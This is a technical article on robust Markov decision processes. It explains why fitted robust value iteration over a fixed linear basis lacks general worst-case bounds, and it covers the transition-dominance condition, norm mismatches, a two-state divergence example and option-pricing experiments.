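# Why fitting a robust value function over a fixed basis gives no worst-case performance bound, and what that means for safe deployment

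## Robust decision problems, fitted value functions and worst-case bounds

A robust Markov decision process (robust MDP) is a model of step-by-step decision making in an environment whose behaviour the decision maker knows only approximately. Researchers use it when they train a controller in a simulator or on recorded data and expect the real system to behave differently. They define a set of plausible environments and look for the policy with the best worst-case performance across the set. When the problem is small enough for a table with one entry per situation, a simple algorithm finds such a policy, and its performance has a proven lower bound that holds in every environment in the set.

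Most practical problems have too many states to list the value of each in a table. The common remedy is to approximate the table by a weighted sum of a few fixed functions, but the proof of a worst-case bound that works for the full table does not hold in general for this approximation. Worst-case performance can still be bounded under extra conditions, though the conditions differ considerably in how often they hold, and the bounds in how large a loss they allow.

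### States, policies and values

In an ordinary Markov decision process, a state describes everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. For a warehouse robot, it might list the position, the load and the battery charge. In each state *s*, the decision maker picks an action *a* and receives a numerical reward r(s, a). The system then moves at random to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. These transition probabilities make up the model. A policy π assigns an action to every state.

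The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by γ^t. A reward a hundred steps ahead counts for about 37% of its full value when γ = 0.99 and almost nothing when γ = 0.9. The value function V^π(s) is the expected sum of all discounted rewards when starting in state *s* and following π.

The discount factor also determines the range of possible values. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, every value lies between −1/(1−γ) and 1/(1−γ), because 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). For γ = 0.99, the range is −100 to 100.

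### The uncertainty set

All of this assumes known transition probabilities, but in practice they have to be estimated. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) observe in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that these estimates are often far from accurate and that the optimal policy can be very sensitive to them. A policy tuned to a slightly wrong model may therefore do much worse than the model predicts.

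Nilim and El Ghaoui and, independently, Iyengar (2005) formulated the robust MDP in the form that most later work uses. Each state-action pair has a set P(s, a) of possible next-state distributions instead of a single one, and together these sets form the uncertainty set. A policy's worst-case value is its lowest value under any model in the uncertainty set, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest worst-case value. *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, the shorter conference version of Nilim and El Ghaoui's work, describes a game between the controller and "nature", an imaginary opponent who picks the transition probabilities to do as much harm as the set allows.

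The uncertainty set can be estimated from data. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* uses a recorded history of the system to derive a confidence region that contains the unknown probabilities with a chosen likelihood, then seeks the policy with the best worst case over that region. The set can also be built around a nominal model, the single model that generates the training data, by including everything within some distance of it. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, Wang and Zou (2021) describe the nominal model as a simulator, or an environment similar to the target from which samples are easier to collect. Their set mixes the nominal distribution *p* with an arbitrary distribution *q*, in proportions 1−R and R. Suppose that under the nominal model an action leads to a state worth 100 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth −100 with probability 0.1, so its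 expected value is 80. If R = 0.1 and no state is worth less than −100, the opponent can raise the probability of the bad outcome to 0.19, which lowers the expected value to 62.

The shape of the set matters as well as its size. Mandal, Murthy and Srikant (2025), in *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation*, use a chi-square set, which contains every distribution *q* for which the sum of (q − p)²/p over next states stays below a radius δ. In the example above, a radius of 0.1 has nearly the same effect as before, since the bad outcome can become about 19.5% likely and the expected value falls to about 61. But the chi-square set only reweights outcomes that are already possible under the nominal model, whereas Wang and Zou's mixture can send the system to any state. A policy that is robust against the chi-square set may therefore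 have no protection against a failure that the simulator leaves out.

Much of the theory also assumes that the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that the opponent can choose the worst distribution separately for each state and action, and a choice in one place never restricts the choices elsewhere or later. In the technical report *Robust dynamic programming*, Iyengar (2002) treats rectangularity as a sort of independence assumption and warns that it does not suit every problem. A wet floor that makes the warehouse robot slip in one aisle probably makes it slip in the next aisle too, but a rectangular set cannot represent that link. The opponent can pair a slippery first aisle with a dry second one if that does the most harm, so the resulting worst case can be worse than on any real floor.

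Iyengar's opponent also has a freedom that looks unrealistic: it may choose a new distribution every time the same state and action come round, whereas the real system usually has fixed probabilities that nobody happens to know. For policies that apply the same rule at every step this turns out to be harmless. Iyengar proves that such a policy has the same worst-case value against an opponent who must commit once as against an opponent who may keep changing. (A decision maker who faces fixed but unknown probabilities could still do better with a policy that learns as it goes, which is a different problem.)

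### The robust Bellman equation and why repeating it works

Rectangularity lets the worst case over whole futures break up into one small worst-case problem per step. Write V⋆(s) for the best worst-case value that any policy can achieve from state *s*. It satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

V⋆(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V⋆(s′) ]

The sum runs over next states s′. The chosen action maximizes the reward plus the discounted worst-case expected value of the next state. If every P(s, a) contains a single distribution, the minimum is unnecessary and the equation becomes the ordinary Bellman equation.

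V⋆ appears on both sides, so the equation does not give V⋆ directly. But the right-hand side defines an update, the robust Bellman operator T, which maps any value function V to a new one, TV. Robust value iteration applies T repeatedly. We can see why this works by measuring the distance between two value functions U and V with the sup norm ‖U − V‖, the largest gap between them at any state.

Fix a state and an action, and let *p* be the distribution in P(s, a) under which V has its lowest expected value. The lowest expected value of U over the same set cannot be higher than the expected value of U under this particular *p*. So

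min E[U] − min E[V] ≤ E_p[U] − E_p[V] = E_p[U − V] ≤ ‖U − V‖

The same argument with U and V exchanged gives the same limit in the other direction. The reward is identical in TU and TV and cancels, and the discount factor multiplies what is left, so for each action the two updated values differ by at most γ‖U − V‖. Taking the maximum over actions cannot widen the gap, because two lists of numbers that differ by at most *c* in every entry have largest entries that differ by at most *c*. Hence

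‖TU − TV‖ ≤ γ‖U − V‖

An update with this property is a contraction: it brings any two value functions closer by a fixed factor. (Where no distribution attains the minimum exactly, Iyengar's proof takes one that comes as close as desired.)

The last inequality in the first line holds because an average of gaps cannot exceed the largest gap, wherever *p* puts its weight. It holds even if the opponent steers towards a state that the nominal model almost never visits, since the sup norm is the largest gap over all states, however rarely they are visited.

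By the standard theory of contractions, exactly one function satisfies V = TV, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting point. Iyengar proves that this function is V⋆, and that policies that depend only on the current state can come arbitrarily close to achieving it. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, an initial table of zeros is wrong by at most 100. Each update cuts the largest error by at least 1%, so after 688 updates it is below 0.1.

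The stopping rule in Iyengar's algorithm does not require knowing V⋆. The updates end once two successive tables differ by less than (1−γ)ε/(4γ) in every state. The table is then within ε/4 of V⋆, and the policy that picks the best-looking action in each state has a worst-case value within ε of the optimum. Nilim and El Ghaoui show that, for several statistically motivated sets, a simple bisection search solves each of the opponent's inner minimisations, and they report that robustness adds "practically no extra computing cost" over ordinary planning. With one table entry per state, the error can therefore be made as small as the user wants with a known amount of computation.

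### When the table is too large

The computation and memory required depend on the number of states, and each quantity added to the description of a state multiplies that number. Researchers call this the curse of dimensionality. Ten quantities at twenty levels each make about ten trillion states. A table with one eight-byte number per state would take up about 80 terabytes, and every update would have to go through the whole table. Wang and Zou point out that storing the model takes even more memory, because it needs an entry for every combination of state, action and next state.

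Tamar, Xu and Mannor (2013), in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning*, brought to robust MDPs the remedy that ordinary planning already used. Pick a modest number of fixed functions of the state, φ₁(s), …, φ_k(s), and consider only value functions of the form

V(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

The functions φ are the features, and together they make up the basis. For the ten-quantity problem, a natural basis would contain a constant, the ten quantities, their squares and their pairwise products. That makes 66 functions, so 66 weights replace ten trillion table entries. The basis is fixed and only the weights change, so the method can only produce value functions that are weighted sums of the features, whatever the data.

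Robust value iteration now needs an extra step, because updating a representable function generally produces one that is not representable. The resulting loop is called fitted robust value iteration and runs as follows.

1. Take the current weights and the value function V they define, and compute the robust Bellman update TV at the states in the data.
2. Find the new weights whose value function lies nearest to TV in the least-squares sense.
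3. Return to the first step with the new weights.

The second step is the projection, usually written Π, so one full pass through the loop applies the projected robust Bellman operator ΠT. Tamar and colleagues use the loop to evaluate a fixed policy, so their update has no maximum over actions. Mandal and colleagues use the best action in each state and hold the current value function fixed while fitting the next one. With a basis of this kind, the algorithm doesn't have to visit all ten trillion states, because averages over a long run of recorded data can approximate the sums in the least-squares step.

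The least-squares step finds the "nearest" function by minimising the average squared error, with each state weighted by how often it appears in the training data. The square root of that average is the weighted norm of the error, which can be quite different from the sup norm. Suppose there are three states in a row, the robust update gives them values of 10, 12 and −50, and the basis can represent only straight lines. The data come from a cautious policy that spends 49% of its time in each of the first two states and 2% in the third. The best-fitting line then has the values 12.2, 7.7 and 3.2. Its error is about 8 in the weighted norm but 53 in the sup norm. The larger figure is the error at the third state, which matters most in a worst-case analysis and which the fit values at 3.2 instead of −50.

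The size of such an error depends partly on coverage, meaning how well the training data cover the states that a policy reaches under the various models in the uncertainty set. It also depends on the basis. Mandal and colleagues measure this second factor by the largest error, over all states and actions, in using the basis to approximate the robust update of a function it can represent. This can be called the closure error. They note that it need not be zero even if the basis can represent the optimal robust values exactly, because the functions computed before reaching those values may have updates that the basis cannot represent.

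### What a bound would have to say

A worst-case performance bound can take two forms. A bound on the loss limits how far a policy falls short of the best achievable, so that V⋆(s) − V^π(s) ≤ B at every state, where V^π now stands for the policy's worst-case value. A floor is a number L(s) such that V^π(s) ≥ L(s) whichever model in the set is true.

A near-optimality bound does not imply a useful performance floor, or vice versa. If the optimum is −90, a policy within 5 of it can still have a value as low as −95. A floor of 40 leaves open whether another policy could guarantee 80. Both guarantees hold only for models inside the uncertainty set. If that set is a confidence region that contains the true model with 95% probability, a floor computed over the whole region holds for the real system with the same probability.

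Iyengar's work gives a convenient test for lower bounds on a policy's worst-case value. Let T_π be the robust update with the actions fixed by π, and let V^π be the worst-case value of π. If a function L satisfies L ≤ T_πL at every state, then L ≤ V^π at every state. Because T_π preserves order, applying it repeatedly gives L ≤ T_πL ≤ T_π(T_πL) ≤ …, and this sequence converges to V^π. L can therefore serve as a certificate for the policy however it was obtained, but the condition must hold at every state, not just those in the data.

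The classic result on losses concerns action values. The robust action value Q⋆(s, a) is the worst-case value of taking action *a* now and acting optimally afterwards, so that V⋆(s) is the largest of the Q⋆(s, a). Suppose an algorithm returns an approximation Q̂ that is within ε of Q⋆ at every state and action. The greedy policy takes, in each state, the action with the largest Q̂. Its worst-case loss is then at most

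2ε/(1−γ)

*An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) proved this for ordinary MDPs, slightly sharpening an earlier result by Dimitri Bertsekas. *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks* (Heger, 1996) extended the analysis to problems where a policy is judged by its worst case. Mandal and colleagues give a proof for robust MDPs with chi-square sets, and the argument is short enough to repeat here.

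At any state, the greedy action's value under Q̂ is at least as high as the best action's. Q̂ overestimates the greedy action by at most ε and underestimates the best action by at most ε, so choosing the greedy action loses at most 2ε if the decision maker acts optimally afterwards. Continuing to act greedily can add further losses. If *v* is the largest loss at any state, the loss from the next state onwards is at most γv after discounting. Therefore v ≤ 2ε + γv, which gives the bound v ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ). As before, the argument uses the worst-case expectation only in that it never increases the largest gap between two functions.

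With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the loss is at most 2 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 20, on the scale that runs from −100 to 100. An error of one part in two thousand of that scale can thus lead to a loss of up to a tenth of it. For rewards between −1 and 1, the scale has width 2/(1−γ), so the bound as a share of the scale is ε, whatever the discount factor. When ε reaches 1, the bound equals the full width of the scale, so it guarantees nothing. At γ = 0.99, an error of 1 is half a percent of the scale, and many people would call a fit that accurate excellent.

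Singh and Yee also caution that a small loss can still matter. Suppose the only reward is a single point for reaching a goal, and a good policy needs 500 steps to get there. At γ = 0.99, that point is worth less than 0.007 at the start, so a policy that never reaches the goal loses only that much. Whether a loss of 20 or of 0.007 is tolerable depends on how the designer set the rewards.

There is also the practical problem, which Singh and Yee acknowledge, that nobody can measure ε without already knowing Q⋆. But one can measure how much a further exact update would change Q̂. If the updated function TQ̂ differs from Q̂ by at most δ at every state and action, the contraction property implies that ε is at most δ/(1−γ). This condition is easy to check for a table. It is hard to check for ten trillion states, because data from a limited set of states can reveal a large change but cannot rule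 one out elsewhere.

The proof of the greedy-policy bound does not depend on how Q̂ was produced, so the bound applies to a function fitted over a basis as well as to a table. The exact robust Bellman operator is a contraction in both cases. With a table, repeated updates therefore converge, which makes ε arbitrarily small and keeps the worst-case loss small. Singh and Yee state that their result does not address whether an algorithm ever reaches a good approximation. Fitting adds a projection after every update, and the combined operation need not be a contraction, so the argument used for a table no longer guarantees convergence or a small ε.

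## Joining robust planning to a fixed basis, 1995–2014

A robust update shrinks the largest gap between two value functions, and a least-squares projection never increases the root-mean-square gap over the training data. Because these guarantees hold for different norms, together they do not show that an update followed by a projection brings two value functions closer. Researchers met the same problem in ordinary MDPs in the 1990s, and their solution became the model for the first robust version. However, that solution relies on data from the process being evaluated, and a robust problem has no single such process.

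### What projection does in each norm

With d(s) for the share of time that the training data spend in state *s*, the weighted norm ‖V‖_d is the square root of Σ d(s)V(s)². The least-squares projection leaves a remainder V − ΠV that is perpendicular to every function the basis can represent. (Two functions are perpendicular here if their products, weighted by d, sum to zero.) Pythagoras' theorem then gives

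‖V‖_d² = ‖ΠV‖_d² + ‖V − ΠV‖_d²

so the projection of a function is never larger than the function itself. Since Π is linear, the same is true of differences, and ‖ΠU − ΠV‖_d ≤ ‖U − V‖_d.

In the sup norm this can fail with as few as two states. Suppose both appear equally often in the data and the basis has a single feature, equal to 1 in the first state and 2 in the second. Every representable function then equals w in the first state and 2w in the second. To project the function that equals 1 in both states, we minimise (1 − w)² + (1 − 2w)², which gives w = 0.6 and fitted values of 0.6 and 1.2. The root-mean-square value has fallen from 1 to 0.95, but the largest value has risen from 1 to 1.2. If an update shrinks the largest gap by 1% and such a projection follows, the gap can still grow by almost 19% overall. Rarely visited states make this worse. If the second state has a feature value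 of 10 and makes up only 1% of the data, the same constant function projects to about 5.5 there.

### Ordinary MDPs and the policy's own data

For ordinary MDPs with a fixed policy, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, found a way to measure both steps in the same norm. Under a fixed policy the states form a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each state depends only on the one before. Their key lemma concerns the operation that replaces V(s) by the expected value of V at the next state. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so

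Σ d(s) (E[V(s′) | s])² ≤ Σ d(s) E[V(s′)² | s]

Let d be the chain's long-run distribution. If we draw a state from d and let the chain take one step, the new state also has distribution d. The right-hand side therefore equals ‖V‖_d², so averaging over next states cannot increase the weighted norm. Discounting shrinks the norm by the factor γ, and the projection does not increase it. An update followed by a projection is thus a contraction in the weighted norm, so repeating it converges to a single answer.

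Temporal-difference learning, the algorithm that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy analysed, approximates these updates by adjusting the weights a little after each observed transition. They proved that the weights converge with probability one if the states come from one endless run of the chain. They also bounded the error of the limit, in the weighted norm, by a multiple of the smallest error the basis allows. The multiple is 1/(1−γ) for TD(0), the simplest version, and falls to 1 for versions that use longer stretches of observed rewards. The method therefore finds the true value function if the basis can represent it, as they point out in a shorter conference paper, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*.

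These results no longer hold when the states are not sampled by following the chain. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy considered a variant of TD(0) that draws states independently from a fixed distribution q and uses the chain only to generate each successor. They showed that for any q over at least two states, and a discount factor close enough to 1, there is a chain and a basis for which the weights diverge. In their example, all costs are zero, every state has the same distribution over next states, and the basis has one feature. The true value function is zero everywhere and a weight of zero represents it exactly, but from any other starting weight the estimate grows without limit.

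The reason is again a mismatch of norms. The projection cannot expand the norm weighted by q, and the update contracts the norm weighted by the chain's own distribution, but neither property need hold in the other norm. This was easy to miss. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy mention an independent convergence proof by F. Pineda, who originally relied on a contraction in a weighted maximum norm, which function approximation does not preserve, and later corrected the proof.

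### Averagers and the sup norm

Another approach keeps the sup norm but changes how the values are fitted. Gordon (1995), in *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming*, treated function approximators as mappings that either expand or contract distances, and proved convergence for a wide class that includes the k-nearest-neighbour method. These approximators are now called averagers. In each state, the fitted value is a weighted average of the target values at certain sample states. The weights are nonnegative, sum to at most 1 and do not depend on the targets.

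If two sets of targets differ by at most *c* at every sample state, their averages also differ by at most *c*, so an averager cannot increase the sup-norm distance between them. The robust update contracts that distance by γ, so the combination does too. This argument does not depend on how often the data visit a state or how far the opponent can move the probabilities. Tamar, Mannor and Xu (2014) note in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs using Function Approximation* that robust value iteration converges for averagers without the condition they need for a general basis. Their examples of averagers are non-overlapping grid tiles, kernel smoothing and k-nearest-neighbour.

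The drawback is that an averager cannot extrapolate. Its weights add up to 1, so its fitted values always lie between the lowest and the highest target. A straight line fitted to the targets 1 and 1 in the two-state example above can reach 1.2, and the same ability to go outside the range of the targets lets a linear or quadratic basis extend a trend from a few observed states to many unobserved ones. Grid tiles are also a fixed basis, with one feature per tile, so some fixed bases do give a sup-norm contraction. But the quadratic basis of 66 functions for the ten-quantity problem is not an averager, and a grid with even two tiles per quantity would have 1,024 features.

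### The projected robust equation

For a general basis, Tamar and colleagues followed the weighted-norm approach. They fix a policy π and look for a representable function that the projected robust Bellman operator leaves unchanged:

Ṽ = ΠT_πṼ

In the ordinary case, the corresponding equation is linear in the weights, so a computer can solve it directly by inverting a matrix. The robust update takes a minimum over models, which makes the equation nonlinear. The equation then has to be solved iteratively, and it is not clear in advance that a solution exists.

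Robust problems add a further difficulty, because Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's proof requires data from the same chain that the Bellman update describes. Here the update describes the opponent's worst-case model, which can change whenever the value function changes, so no single data set can match all of these models. Tamar and colleagues point out that the same difficulty arises in off-policy learning, which evaluates one process with data from another.

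They deal with it by limiting how much the two processes may differ. Let p̂(s′ | s) be the probability of moving from *s* to s′ in the process that generates the data. The transition-dominance condition requires a number β below 1 such that

γ p(s′ | s) ≤ β p̂(s′ | s)

for every state *s*, every next state s′ and every distribution *p* that the opponent may choose there. The data must also visit every state with positive probability.

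### Why the condition gives a contraction

The proof is like the one for a table until the third step. It starts with any two value functions, U and V.

1. Fix a state *s* where T_πU(s) is at least as large as T_πV(s), and let *p* be the distribution that gives V its lowest expected value. As with a table, T_πU(s) − T_πV(s) ≤ γE_p[U − V].
2. Replacing U − V by its absolute value can only increase the right-hand side, which becomes Σ γp(s′ | s) |U(s′) − V(s′)|.
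3. By the transition-dominance condition, this sum is at most β Σ p̂(s′ | s) |U(s′) − V(s′)|. The opponent's distribution has now disappeared, and only the data's distribution remains.
4. The same steps with U and V exchanged cover the states where T_πV is larger. So |T_πU(s) − T_πV(s)| ≤ β Σ p̂(s′ | s) |U(s′) − V(s′)| at every state.
5. Take the weighted norm of both sides. The sum on the right is an average over next states in the data's own chain, and Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's lemma shows that such averaging cannot increase the norm weighted by d. Therefore ‖T_πU − T_πV‖_d ≤ β‖U − V‖_d.
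6. Projection does not expand this norm, so ‖ΠT_πU − ΠT_πV‖_d ≤ β‖U − V‖_d.

The proof for a table works in the sup norm, so it does not need the third step. The weighted norm gives little weight to gaps at rarely visited states, and an opponent who could send the system to those states often would turn a small weighted error into a large one. The condition prevents this by limiting how much more often any transition can occur under the opponent than in the data.

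Under this condition, the projected robust equation therefore has exactly one solution, and repeated updates converge to it. Tamar and colleagues add that when the sums are estimated from a recorded trajectory, the weights converge to the same solution with probability one as the trajectory and the number of repetitions grow.

### How strict the condition is

Both *p* and p̂ sum to 1 over next states, so β cannot be smaller than γ if the process does not end. The opponent can therefore multiply a probability by at most β/γ, which is less than 1/γ. This limits the relative increase to about 11% at γ = 0.9 and about 1% at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.99, a probability of 0.1 in the data can rise only to about 0.101.

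In the previous section's example, an action leads to a bad outcome with probability 0.1, and Wang and Zou's mixture set with R = 0.1 raised that probability to 0.19. The new probability is 1.9 times the old one, so the condition fails for every discount factor above about 0.53. If their set allows a transition that the nominal model does not, then p̂ = 0 and *p* is above 0, and the condition fails at every positive discount factor. The contraction proof therefore does not cover any failure that the data-generating process cannot produce.

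A designer who runs a simulator can choose p̂ to suit the uncertainty set. In the same example, suppose the bad outcome's probability lies between 0.1 and 0.19, so the good outcome's lies between 0.81 and 0.9. The two upper limits sum to 1.09. A simulator that produces bad and good outcomes in the ratio 19 to 90 satisfies the condition for every discount factor below 1/1.09, or about 0.92, which is much better than 0.53. In general, some choice of p̂ works if and only if γ times the sum of the upper limits is below 1. At γ = 0.99, the sum can be at most about 1.01, so even the best choice works only if the opponent can vary the probabilities very little.

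Confidence intervals show roughly how much data this requires. Suppose the system moves up or down with a probability near one half, and the uncertainty set is a 95% interval around the observed frequency. At γ = 0.99, the interval can extend at most about half a percentage point to each side, which takes roughly 38,000 observed transitions. At γ = 0.999, the requirement rises to about 3.8 million. If the probabilities differ from state to state, each state needs that many observations.

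Tamar and colleagues acknowledged in 2013 that the condition may look quite restrictive when γ is close to 1, and that they knew of no relaxation that works for general features. They also knew of off-policy algorithms that converge even when the projected operator is not a contraction, but did not pursue them because "not much can be said about the solution itself". Later researchers developed robust methods that avoid the condition.

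### From a weighted error to a worst-case error

The contraction also bounds the error. V^π is the fixed point of T_π, so ΠV^π = ΠT_πV^π, and the triangle inequality gives

‖Ṽ − V^π‖_d ≤ ‖ΠT_πṼ − ΠT_πV^π‖_d + ‖ΠV^π − V^π‖_d ≤ β‖Ṽ − V^π‖_d + ‖ΠV^π − V^π‖_d

The error of the fitted function is therefore at most 1/(1−β) times the smallest error the basis allows. Tamar and colleagues state this bound explicitly in the 2014 version, and it has the same form as Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's bound for TD(0).

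Tsitsiklis and Van Roy credit V. Papavassiliou with an improvement to their bound, and the same idea reduces the factor here. The error splits into two perpendicular parts, the unavoidable error V^π − ΠV^π and the avoidable error ΠV^π − Ṽ, and the contraction limits the avoidable part to β times the total. Pythagoras' theorem then replaces 1/(1−β) with 1/√(1−β²). For β = 0.995, the factor drops from 200 to about 10. If the basis could at best represent the worst-case values with a weighted error of 0.1, the fitted function would have a weighted error of at most about 1, which looks good on a scale from −100 to 100.

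However, the weighted error is an average over the data. The error at a single state with visiting share d(s) can be as large as the weighted error divided by √d(s). With a weighted error of 1, the value of a state that makes up one ten-thousandth of the data could be wrong by 100, which is half the width of the scale. The classic bound on the loss of a greedy policy requires a small error at every state and action, and this result does not guarantee that for rarely visited ones.

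### A two-state example

The states and feature from the projection example also show how the method can diverge and how far the condition is from being exact. Suppose all rewards are zero. Every policy then earns zero under every model, so the worst-case value is zero in both states, and the weight w = 0 represents it exactly. In the data, each state leads to either state with probability ½, so both appear equally often. The opponent can raise the probability of moving to the second state to as much as ½ + e.

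Start from a negative weight, so that the fitted values are w and 2w and the second state looks worse. The opponent raises its probability as far as possible, and the worst-case expected value of the next state is

(½ − e)w + (½ + e)2w = (1.5 + e)w

This is the same from both states, so after discounting, the robust update is a constant function equal to γ(1.5 + e)w. Projecting a constant function gives a weight of 0.6 times the constant. One pass therefore multiplies the weight by γ(0.9 + 0.6e).

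The transition-dominance condition requires γ(½ + e) ≤ β/2, so β must be at least γ(1 + 2e). At γ = 0.99, this minimum is 0.99 + 1.98e.

| Extra probability e | Smallest possible β | Weight multiplier per pass | Dominance condition | Negative starting weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.891 | holds | converges |
| 0.005 | 0.9999 | 0.894 | holds | converges |
| 0.1 | 1.188 | 0.950 | fails | converges |
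| 0.184 | 1.354 | 1.0003 | fails | diverges very slowly |
| 0.25 | 1.485 | 1.040 | fails | diverges |
| 0.5 | 1.980 | 1.188 | fails | diverges |

The condition fails once e exceeds about 0.005, but divergence begins only near e = 0.184, so the condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. With e = 0.25 and a starting weight of −1, the fitted values diverge, reaching about −48 and −96 after 100 passes. The true values are zero, which the basis can represent exactly, so a richer basis would not necessarily prevent divergence.

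With the same loop, a positive starting weight converges to zero for every e. The first state now has the worse estimated value, so the opponent does not make the second more likely, and each pass multiplies the weight by 0.891. A user who tried only positive starting weights would not see the problem.

If e stays at 0.25 but every step earns a reward of −1, the true value is −100 in both states and the projected robust equation has no solution. With a reward of +1, the true value is 100 in both states and the equation has two solutions, at weights of about 5.5 and −15.2. An ordinary linear equation in one unknown can lack a solution, but it cannot have exactly two. Both results occur because the minimum makes the update follow one straight line for positive weights and another for negative ones.

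The condition also has to hold everywhere except on transitions into terminal states, where the process ends and the values are known. If it fails for a few other states, storing their values exactly and fitting only the rest does not guarantee that the repeated updates converge. Tamar and colleagues report a counterexample in which the condition fails for a single state, the method does not approximate that state's value, and the updates still diverge.

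### Discount factors and model shifts in reversible chains

A more recent result on ordinary off-policy learning gives a different condition with a similar trade-off. *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (Overmars, Goseling and Boucherie, 2025) studies chains in which, in the long run, the system moves from state *i* to state *j* as often as from *j* to *i*. Random walks on a weighted graph are the standard example. The learner evaluates one fixed chain, with no opponent, using states from another chain that allows the same transitions.

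They compare the two chains by the ratio of each transition's probability to that of the reverse transition. Suppose these ratios differ between the chains by at most a factor c in either direction. TD(0) then converges with probability one if

γ < 2/(c + 1)

When the chains are identical, c = 1 and the discount factor can be anything below 1, as in Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's result. The discount factor must be below 0.8 when c = 1.5 and below 0.5 when c = 3.

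In one example, a walk on a line moves right with probability 0.5 in the data and 0.6 in the chain under evaluation. The ratio of right to left moves changes from 1 to 1.5, so the theorem requires γ < 0.8. The transition-dominance condition is slightly less strict here and requires γ < 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. Overmars and colleagues also derive a sharper limit for walks whose probabilities are the same in every state, and it allows discount factors up to about 0.91 in this example. At γ = 0.99, the sharper limit permits a shift from 0.5 to about 0.51, roughly twice the shift that the dominance condition permits. The two models therefore still have to be nearly identical when the planning horizon is long.

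None of these limits is exact. Overmars and colleagues searched numerically for the largest discount factor at which their convergence criterion still held for simple random walks, and found a significant gap between this value and their bounds. There is a similar gap in the two-state example if the opponent always uses the largest shift. The sharper test behind their theorem then allows e up to about 0.01 at γ = 0.99, while the true threshold is 0.184. How large a shift is harmless depends on the features as well as the transition probabilities, so conditions that have to work for every basis are stricter than a favourable basis requires.

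### Improving the policy

To find a good policy rather than evaluate a fixed one, Tamar and colleagues put the evaluation method inside a loop they call approximate robust policy iteration. It uses features of state-action pairs, so the fitted function estimates the robust action value Q^π(s, a), the worst-case value of taking action *a* and then following π. In each round, they take the greedy policy for the current weights, run the projected robust update for that policy until the weights settle, and pass the new weights to the next round. In the 2014 version, they run only a few inner updates per round because these converge quickly in practice.

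The 2013 version gives no bound on the policy that comes out of this loop, but the 2014 version does. Suppose that in every round the fitted action values are within δ of the current policy's true worst-case action values. In the long run, the worst-case action values of the policies are then within

2γδ/(1−γ)²

of the optimal ones. The result extends a bound for ordinary policy iteration from a textbook by Bertsekas. Its proof uses the contraction of the exact robust operators and the fact that they preserve order, so it applies to robust problems with any rectangular uncertainty set and does not depend on how the values were fitted.

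At γ = 0.99, the bound is 19,800δ. If values run from −100 to 100, it guarantees nothing once δ exceeds about 0.01, and guaranteeing a loss below 20 requires a δ of about 0.001. The classic greedy-policy bound was 200ε at the same discount factor, where ε is the error relative to the optimal values. Here, each round evaluates a different policy and its errors affect the choice of the next one, which adds another factor of about 1/(1−γ).

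This bound also doesn't match the one for policy evaluation. Its δ must cover the largest error at any state and action, whereas the policy-evaluation bound, which follows from transition dominance, limits only the root-mean-square error over the data. Tamar and colleagues mention that Munos (2003) had derived root-mean-square bounds for ordinary approximate policy iteration, and that extending them to the robust case "requires further work". So in 2014 the theory could show that each evaluation converges and that accurate evaluations lead to a good policy, but not that the evaluations are accurate at every state and action, as the policy bound requires.

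The largest error is at most the weighted error divided by the square root of the smallest visiting share. With ten trillion states, each state's share is one in ten trillion even if the data are spread equally, so the bound is about 3.2 million times the weighted error. To guarantee a δ of 0.01, the weighted error would have to be around three billionths. A finite worst-case bound therefore exists when the dominance condition holds for every policy in the loop, but it is far too loose to use for a problem of this size.

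The condition is also hard to satisfy for every policy in the loop. For action values, it applies to pairs of next state and next action. The data contain such a pair only if the exploration policy, which chooses the actions during data collection, takes that action after reaching that state. The exploration policy must therefore choose the evaluated policy's action with a probability greater than γ, even if the transition probabilities are known exactly. Two policies that take different actions in the same state cannot both meet this requirement with the same data unless γ is below ½. The loop could collect new data for every policy, but it would then lose the convenience of using a single recorded data set.

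### Optimal stopping and the option experiments

The problem with actions disappears in optimal stopping, where the only decision is when to end the process. Stopping leads to a terminal state, and the condition exempts such transitions. Wherever a policy continues, it has the same transition probabilities as the policy that never stops. Tamar and colleagues prove that if the condition holds for the policy that never stops, it holds for every other policy. One data set can therefore be used throughout the loop. They add in 2014 that this makes it easier to choose an exploration policy but does not relax the limits on the uncertainty set and the discount factor.

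Their test problem is an American put option, which lets its owner sell an asset at a fixed price on or before a given date. The state is the asset's price and the time. The owner either holds the option or exercises it, and exercising pays the fixed price minus the current price if this is positive. At each step the price rises or falls by a constant factor, and the trader has to estimate the fixed probability that it rises. The value of exercising is known, so only the value of holding has to be fitted. The basis consists of radial basis functions, which are smooth bumps centred at different combinations of price and time.

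In each run of the 2013 experiment, Tamar and colleagues used a set of price histories from the true model to estimate the probability of an upward move and compute a confidence interval around it. The robust version of the algorithm planned against the whole interval, and the nominal version used only the estimate. Both learned from the same simulated price paths, on which nobody ever exercised the option, and both were then tested on new paths from the true model. Over 200 independent runs, the robust policy earned more in the lower percentiles of total reward and less in the higher ones. The difference was larger with wider confidence intervals and smaller with more data, as one would expect if the robust policy gave up some large gains to avoid poor results.

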